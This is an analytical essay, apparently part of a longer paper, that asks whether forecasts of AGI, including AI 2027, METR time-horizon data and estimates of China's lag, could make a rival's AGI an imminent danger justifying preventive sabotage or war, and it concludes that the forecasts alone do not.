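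One reply is that states don't need a date because they can watch for an event. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states treat an intelligence recursion as a line that a rival must not cross. They report an objection from David Abecassis, another writer on AI deterrence, that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if it turned out to be faster. They also say that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations.

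This reply makes the argument more practical, but it drops the claim that a forecast alone can create an emergency. If the line is a recursion, the last chance comes when there is good evidence that a rival has started one or is about to. A forecast that this will happen in two years is a reason to improve intelligence and agree on inspections now. This evidence may be hard to get. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

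A better reply is that there may never be a moment that looks like the last chance to act. Suppose a rival's lead will become irreversible at some point in the next five years, with each month equally likely. Waiting one month would carry only a one-in-sixty chance of being too late. That risk looks acceptable, and the risk of waiting another month will keep looking acceptable for a long time, but a state that waits all five years will certainly have missed its chance. Someone who demands proof that time is running out may therefore be asking for something nobody can provide.

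This is a serious problem for the imminence requirement. A small monthly risk can justify measures that do little harm or that a state can reverse, as Frisch and Peierls's fear of starting too late justified early work on a bomb. It is a much weaker reason to do certain and irreversible harm, because each month of waiting may also bring new evidence or an agreement. The case changes if the state learns that the risk over the next month is one in three, but to learn this, it would need to know something about the rival's progress.

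### An argument open to both rivals

China could make the same last-chance argument. The article in TIME accepts this and predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would threaten sabotage if the United States approached superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja cite critics who estimate that China and the United States are probably only months apart. If so, both might approach the decisive point at nearly the same time, and each could claim that its last chance to act was about to pass.

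On Ferzan's account, self-defence is a response to an aggressor, so two states cannot both be defending themselves against each other merely because each fears the other's progress. If each is permitted to strike to stop the other from gaining a lead, each has a new reason to fear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

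They reply that the symmetry is useful. If each side knows that the other would sabotage a bid for dominance, both may hold back and agree to inspections instead. This argument for deterrence has some merit, though in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads the original paper as a forecast that states will use force to stop their rivals, possibly including physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Even if mutual threats are useful, it doesn't follow that either side would be justified in carrying them out.

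Hendrycks and Khoja also make the moral reply that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is itself coercive and could count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. This is the best way to connect the argument from a last chance with a threat already under way. If a rival had announced that it meant to dominate everyone, refused all inspection and protected its data centres against attack, its conduct would be evidence of its intentions as well as its capability. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such conduct would amply confirm a rival's belligerence.

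But this reply counts against anyone who races for dominance, including a government that does so because it fears China. A country can't consistently treat a rival's bid for supremacy as an attack and its own as a precaution. An advocate could answer that only one of the two governments would abuse its power. That may be true, but the argument would then rest again on the character of the regime, which Walzer found insufficient to justify the Iraq war.

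### Would every shift of power count?

Statesmen used the last-chance argument long before AI. Walzer quotes Francis Bacon, who advised rulers in the seventeenth century to keep watch so that no neighbour grew strong enough to trouble them. Bacon thought a "just fear of an imminent danger" was a lawful cause of war even if nobody had struck a blow, and he counted a neighbour's growth in territory or trade as such a danger. Walzer points out that a danger can be imminent in this sense without being hours or days away.

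The argument for preventive war is that a state loses less by fighting early, before the balance of power shifts against it, than by fighting later at worse odds. Walzer grants that this is plausible, but power among states is always shifting, and a rule that permitted war at each shift would produce many wars. He examines the War of the Spanish Succession, which began after the French king's grandson inherited the Spanish throne. Britain and its allies feared that France and Spain would unite and dominate Europe. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in the 1750s, drew up criteria for legitimate preventive war with this case in mind, but admitted that the allies' policy had proved "too suspicious".

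Huntsman's more recent example of how far this reasoning can go is Vice President Dick Cheney's view that if there was even a one per cent chance that Pakistan was helping al-Qaeda build a weapon of mass destruction, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Almost any shift in a rival's abilities carries a one per cent chance of a very large harm.

The best reply is that AGI is a special case. Most shifts of power are reversible, because the weaker state can find allies, copy its rival or catch up later, as the Soviet Union did about four years after Hiroshima. The advocate can limit the argument to shifts that would be permanent and would leave everyone else defenseless against one state. This limit would exclude the Spanish succession, Iraq and nearly every other case that worried Walzer.

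This restriction limits the argument only if people can recognise a permanent shift beforehand, and their record is poor. Eighteenth-century British statesmen feared a "universal monarchy" over Europe, which must have seemed permanent to them. Rendall and colleagues note that states have historically started preventive wars when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that this would happen over AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Clear signs of such an explosion would also be the strongest evidence that the last chance was near, and forecasts that AGI will arrive soon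 do not by themselves provide that evidence.

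## Forecasts of AGI, from AI 2027 to the expert panels

AGI forecasters first have to decide what to measure and what would count as AGI's arrival, because there is no agreement that anyone has built it. By contrast, the American estimates of when Iraq could have a nuclear bomb concerned a weapon that already existed elsewhere. The forecasters' median dates for AGI range from the next year or two to the late 2040s.

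The best-known forecast of short timelines is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was its lead author. In the story, AI agents take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and each generation builds a smarter successor. Vice President JD Vance mentioned the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026).

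The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence than the authors had. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, although he still thought 2027 the most likely year. Others on the team had later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another member of the team, suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that the writer saw about an 80 per cent chance that events would move more slowly.

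### How a short forecast is made

Many short forecasts start from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They gave the same tasks to AI models and, for each model, fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of o3, then one of the best models, at around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

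A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, and warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do whatever a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

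To get a date from this, a forecaster estimates the horizon that a milestone would require and counts the doublings needed to reach it. Suppose the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and AI needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, to take over a company's coding. That would take about seven doublings, which would finish in June 2030 at seven months each, or in September 2028 at four months each.

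The pace therefore matters a great deal, and recent estimates put it higher. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In April the AI Futures Project assumed a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, argues that the pace will probably fall again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

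The choice of threshold is even less certain. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the time horizon should come faster than the last, and that assumption alone can move the date by years.

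For these reasons, they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, the speed-up is 2x and the gain over working alone is 1x. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were that the speed-up was 2x, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1x to 19x, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

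The weak point is the starting value. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though it thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported a typical speed-up of 4x. In the same calculation, the automated coder arrives in October 2029 with a starting value of 1.1x and in September 2027 with 4x. People who agree about everything else can still make forecasts two years apart because nobody knows how useful the tools are today.

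An automated coder falls short of AGI because it writes the software for experiments, but somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Their next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The milestone after that is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. The forecasters expect these steps to follow quickly because AI would be doing the research. In AI 2027, the sequence from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Lifland and his co-authors have since allowed for the time it takes to train each new model, which makes such a fast sequence less likely.

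### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has few tasks hard enough to find the limits of the best models. Even after it enlarged the set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and a small change in the fitted curve can change the estimate a lot.

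METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also noisy. METR (2026) thinks this would generally inflate the 50 per cent horizons of the most capable models. One correction cuts those horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. A 30 per cent error is about half a doubling, or two months at the recent pace, so it matters much less to a forecast than the choice of threshold. During 2025, models were improving on tasks of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* objects that there were only 14 tasks in this range and their topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to.

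The bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble the work that matters. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agents it tests do worse on messier ones. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that one good model of late 2025 had a horizon of about two minutes for real-world coffee making. These gaps matter a lot to forecasters unless they expect AI to automate AI research first and use the results to solve everything else.

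### The revisions

The authors of AI 2027 have changed their dates several times. These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland's first two dates come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The forecasts at the start of 2026 followed a new version of the group's forecasting model. Newspapers reported them as a large shift to later dates, with coding automated in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. This was partly a misunderstanding. According to Longterm Wiki, the authors replied that their medians had shifted gradually, and changed the default settings on their website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce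 the confusion.

The medians also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

The next revision was much larger. METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 people and saw internal data on unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR staff would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that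 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland had thought that automating coding alone would take until 2030.

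This evidence deserves weight because METR is independent and saw more than any outsider had before, but there are also good reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. The measured part of the case is an index of benchmark scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR got 1.4 times when it included every developer's models. Anthropic may simply have been catching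 up on tests that its earlier models did badly on.

Some of the remaining evidence is weaker still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If research went 12 times as fast, models would be improving by much more than a factor of two. Either staff overrate the help they get, or something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments, limits the research.

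### What experts and company leaders expect

Larger groups of experts have given much later dates. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. The experts answered before most of the progress described here, and Rendall and colleagues add that timelines have since shortened quickly, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade.

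The leaders of AI companies are among them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called human-level AI "probably three to five years away" (both cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). Both men know the technology well, but their companies gain if investors believe them.

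Differences in definition do not explain the gap between the survey and the shortest forecasts. In November Lifland and his co-authors gave probabilities of 35 to 65 per cent that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That standard seems at least as demanding as the survey's, yet the survey's median date was about twenty years later. Its experts answered three years before METR's report, and some would presumably give earlier dates now. They expected AI to outperform people on most tasks much later than Lifland and his co-authors did, but more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of that point.

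### Who has been wrong so far

The recent record favours those who expected fast progress. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's January figures showed horizons growing much faster than METR first estimated. Even people with short timelines have expected too little. Less than three months before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would by now be speeding up progress as much as the report implied. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the report, adds that the AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

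Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another such miss. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can immediately check the answer. On ordinary work inside AI companies, he thinks time horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

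The same forecasters have also made errors in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent and then to a range of 70 to 90. A writer at Second Thoughts objected that even 65 per cent overstated progress, because much of it came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to real work was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue, a fair sign that people find the products useful, had since overtaken the scenario.

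Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian, according to HotNews.ro, that an AI would need many more practical skills for AI 2027 to come true, and that people were starting to see how much inertia there is in the real world. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's trend said little about AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since become steeper, which undermines the second claim. The first is still right, because a time horizon measured on tidy software tasks can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do everything else.

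The disagreement is largely about whether AI research resembles well-defined software tasks or the messier work found elsewhere. AI may soon automate the research if it is mostly engineering with measurable results, and inertia in other fields will not delay that step. If the research depends on judgement about what to try, progress on checkable tasks is a poor guide to when AI will automate it. METR's findings are consistent with both views. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in that assessment. McCandlish takes METR to be saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself.

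A government could reasonably move its own estimate some way towards the short forecasts after this year. It would be less reasonable to adopt the shortest one, which was published within a week of the evidence and came with a warning that its modelling might contain errors.

### The chance of AGI within two years

A median is not much use for judging whether a danger is close, because it does not show how likely an early date is. We can estimate that roughly by assuming that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that AGI has still not arrived halves every *m* years. After two years that chance is 2^(−2/*m*), so the chance that AGI has arrived is 1 − 2^(−2/*m*).

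The formula gives 50 per cent for a median two years away, 21 per cent for a median six years away (which might suit somebody who expects AGI within a decade), and 7 per cent for the survey's date, about 20 years away. Somebody who thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 has a median only about 14 months away, which gives about 70 per cent.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is a simplification, and real forecasts do not all fit it. Lifland's median in August was about 41 months away, so a constant chance would have put his 90 per cent date near the end of 2037. His actual date was 2070, because he thought that AGI might take a very long time if the present wave of investment did not produce it. The formula could also give too high a figure for the survey, if its experts thought AGI nearly impossible in the 2020s and likely only later. But it shows that accepting a median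 of 2047 does not entitle a person to treat AGI in 2028 as impossible.

### Close, or only possible?

Suppose a government accepts the 7 per cent figure and believes that a hostile power with AGI would be as terrible as anything Walzer had in mind. Does it face a danger that is close, or one that might turn out to be close?

One answer is that the choice of words doesn't matter, because a government should care about expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability), and 7 per cent of an enormous harm is still enormous. This is a good way to decide how much to spend on precautions, since it makes sense to buy fire insurance even when a fire is unlikely.

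Expected harm doesn't work as an account of closeness because it ignores the date. A 7 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next two years and a 7 per cent chance of the same catastrophe in the 2060s have the same expected harm, but only the first could be imminent. Judging closeness by expected harm also allows the size of a harm to make up for its distance in time, as the White House did over Iraq.

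The expected-harm argument also tends to use the wrong probability, because the figures above are for AGI arriving anywhere. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 21 per cent chance of AGI within two years, a one-in-four chance that the rival gets it first, and an even chance that the rival would then promptly use it to dominate others, the chance of that domination is under 3 per cent. Only the part of this risk that an extreme measure would remove could count in favour of the measure, as with the bombing of German cities.

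Walzer tied the case for bombing German cities to how certain a German victory looked without it, so he seems to require more than a worrying chance of harm. This fits how people ordinarily use the word "imminent". A doctor who tells a patient that he has a 7 per cent chance of a heart attack in the next two years will probably prescribe a drug, but neither would call a heart attack imminent. People do call a volcanic eruption imminent when volcanologists think it is more likely than not to happen this week, even though it may not happen. To be imminent in this sense, a harm must be both soon and likely, and a high degree of one can't make up for a complete lack of the other.

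By that standard, the survey's date does not make AGI close, and a median six years away, with about one chance in five, probably doesn't either. But someone who believes the November forecast, on evidence and after looking for reasons to doubt it, thinks AGI is more likely than not within two years and can fairly say that it is near in time. That doesn't establish that the harm is near, which depends on what a rival would do with AGI and how soon.

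A serious objection to treating low probabilities so calmly is that uncertainty gives no clear reason to wait. If forecasters disagree by about twenty years, a government knows neither that AGI is close nor that it has time. Its advisers may be repeating the mistake of the CIA, which expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, and this year's errors have mostly been of that kind.

It should not favour waiting in general. A government that puts the matter off for twenty years because of the 2047 date has misread the forecast. A 7 per cent chance is reason enough to protect AI companies against theft, learn what rivals are doing, and start negotiations that might take years, just as the chance of an early Soviet bomb was reason enough to build defences.

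Killing innocent people is different because they have a right not to be killed, and they don't lose that right when experts disagree. "We cannot be sure that there is time" is true of nearly every grave danger anyone has imagined, and it was General Groves's reason for continuing to fear a German bomb in 1944. To override people's rights, a leader needs positive grounds for thinking that time has run out.

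However, some dangers may give no clear sign until it is too late, and a government that insists on positive grounds will sometimes fail to prevent one. Anyone who accepts an imminence condition has to accept some losses of this kind, because a condition that never stopped a government from doing something useful would not restrain it at all. The losses will be smaller if the government has used the uncertain years to build defences and find better ways of telling how close a rival is.

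### Can an emergency come and go with the forecasts?

Suppose a government judged AGI to be close whenever the median forecast was less than about three years away, and took its medians from Kokotajlo. The median would have been near that threshold when he published AI 2027, above it at the start of 2026, and well below it by April. If the government had followed Lifland instead, the median would still have been above the threshold in August and far below it in November. In both cases its judgment would have changed even though no rival's army moved on any of these dates. If it had relied on the 2023 survey, the median would never have come near the threshold.

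An emergency can in principle end when people learn something, because leaders can only act on the evidence they have. Walzer thinks the atomic scientists' emergency ended with a discovery about Germany. Evidence can also start an emergency. METR's report concerned a real change in how fast one company was working, and a forecaster would have been stubborn to ignore it.

Other revisions had less to do with events. The dates at the start of 2026 came from a rebuilt forecasting model, and some later changes reflect second thoughts about its settings. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one participant compared his forecast with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the comparison after rechecking his numbers. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". The admission is honest, but it would be alarming if his forecast were about to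 be used to justify an attack.

A median that has moved a lot may still be right. Good forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and if they could predict the direction of their next revision, they should have made it already. But frequent large revisions show wide uncertainty, so a leader should give less weight to the newest date. An attack cannot be undone if, three months later, the median moves back. Before an extreme measure, it seems fair to require that the danger look close under different methods and to people who usually disagree, and that it continue to look close for as long as it is safe to wait.

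The August forecasts partly met this test, since three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. But the same three people chose the inputs, and within three months they had concluded that all the dates were too late. The uncertainty also won't necessarily shrink steadily over time. Someone from the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should make the forecasters more confident on average, but that they might become less confident if progress looked slow, because the possible dates would spread over many more years.

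The short forecasts also depend on whether people choose to slow down. Lifland and his co-authors predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately does so, and they published the prediction to argue that companies should. They see the nearness of AGI as a reason to stop racing, because they think nobody is on track to make such a system safe, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A government that quotes their dates to justify going faster is helping to make their assumption of no slowdown come true.

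The strongest evidence that AGI is near also comes from inside an American company. It suggests that the United States may soon have AGI, which would put China in more immediate danger than America unless China is close behind.

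## China's AI programme in 2026

Most AGI forecasts are about when the first developer will build it, and at present that would probably be an American company. People who say that a rival's AGI puts the United States in imminent danger nearly always mean China, so they need a forecast of when China will build AGI. To derive one from a general AGI forecast, they have to know how far behind China is and whether its government is trying to catch up.

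### How far behind?

The best-known measurement covers something slightly different, the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months and 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a gap of three months and 7 points.

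The gap between China and America could be larger or smaller than the four months by which open models trail closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, but the open group excludes any model a Chinese company keeps to itself and includes American open models. Companies also use models internally before they release them, as Anthropic was doing when METR studied it.

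The gap looks somewhat wider on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model on cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, based only on cyber tasks.

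*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied in full to Epoch's four-month figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. The post also says that private tests may overstate the lag of Chinese models, because testers often use outside hosting companies to stop their questions leaking, and some hosts may run the models badly.

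So a lag of four to eight months seems a fair guess for released models, though there is considerable doubt about what either country has not released.

### From a lag to a date

If both countries keep the same pace, someone who expects an American company to have AGI by the end of 2027 should expect a Chinese company to have it between the end of April and the end of August 2028. On that assumption, short timelines do imply that China's AGI is close.

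But the pace may not stay the same. METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an American company keeps up a doubled pace and reaches AGI in 24 months, doing work that would once have taken 48. A Chinese company that starts four months behind and stays at the old pace would need 52 months, so it would arrive 28 months after the American one.

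This is an extreme case. Chinese researchers can use AI too, and a follower can copy the leader, which is partly why the Soviet bomb came sooner than the CIA expected. The average lead that Epoch measured would also disappear if American companies stopped for four months and Chinese companies did not.

China could still reach AGI first even if it lags behind the United States. Its chance of doing so depends on uncertainty about the size of the gap when AGI arrives, rather than about the arrival date. Suppose China is expected to be seven months behind and the errors in that estimate follow a bell curve. If there is a two-in-three chance that the true gap will be within six months of the estimate, China has about a 12 per cent chance of being first. If that range is widened to a year either way, its chance rises to about 28 per cent.

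The range is probably wider if AGI is further off, because there is more time for somebody to stumble or find a better method. This is awkward for people who cite short timelines as the reason to fear a Chinese victory, because the sooner AGI comes, the more likely today's leader is to still be ahead.

### Chips

American export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese companies. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the Chinese had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own chips, and guessed that they were "probably many years behind".

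Bessent was defending his government's policy, and he gave no figures. But he could be right about chips while Epoch is roughly right about models. China would then be years behind in making chips but, so far, only months behind in the models it builds with them. Judging its progress on models from its chip production would be a mistake similar to the one the CIA made when it reasoned from Soviet uranium supplies.

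Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have not had to rely on chips in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. An October 2023 rule forbade sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out time on them, so Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips appeared to be able to rent them in nearby countries.

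Some chips may also have reached China illegally. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) names Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that supplies computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If they did, an estimate of China's computing power based only on lawful sales would be too low.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that it said would stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing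 power. The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, and it can apply to chips that are already installed. It is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. That is very few for a company training a leading model.

The rule should hurt Chinese companies that train their models abroad, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report from the day of the announcement. How much it will hurt them depends on enforcement, and the same report mentions claims that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. The rule cannot have affected the lag that Epoch measured,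 because Chinese companies trained those models before it existed.

A chip shortage might matter more later than it does now. If AI takes over AI research, the number of artificial researchers a company can run will depend on how many chips it has. A country that has kept up by using scarce chips cleverly could then fall behind quickly.

The controls also affect who can claim that this is the last chance to act. The United States has the better chips and only began to close the rental route in November, so it can hardly say that it has run out of milder ways to stay ahead. The Chinese government has a slightly better claim to be running out of time, because its companies are losing access to computing power.

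### What the Chinese government wants

A government can be close to having a weapon without wanting it, as Germany's decision in 1942 suggests, so intent matters as well as the lag. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think Chinese officials are talking or acting, at least in public, as though they mean to beat the Americans to it. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, as saying that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that a race would justify, though Rendall and colleagues allow that some of the people making this case believe it.

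Xi Jinping's speeches fit this reading. In Shanghai in July he urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help poorer ones develop their AI capabilities, and said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). At a summit of the BRICS countries he proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform. These proposals concern access to AI and do not set reaching AGI first as a goal. A government that wanted sole control of AGI would also probably not let its companies give their best models away.

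There are several reasons for caution. A country that is behind has good reason to praise sharing. Free models win users and influence, and releasing them gives up little while somebody else has better ones. The policy could change if a Chinese company took the lead. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies might build AGI whether or not their government had made it a goal, since they are already training general-purpose models a few months behind the best.

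China could also have a secret state programme, but the mere possibility should not count for much, as General Groves's long fear of a German bomb showed. A crash programme to build AGI would need a great many chips, a lot of electricity and most of the country's best researchers, so foreign intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing it.

The public evidence suggests that China's government wants the country to be strong in AI and to spread its use, but there is little sign that it has staked everything on AGI. The "yet" in Rendall and colleagues' judgement is important because that could change fast, as Soviet policy did when Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

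### The talks

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for machines that far exceed human abilities. The Chinese government called the talks an "AI Dialogue". Both governments' statements promised a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

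Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the United States and China and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing for supremacy.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule came into force (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (both accounts are quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military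 Situations*, 2026).

The details of the incident channel were still to come on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Trump said in his summit speech that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI.

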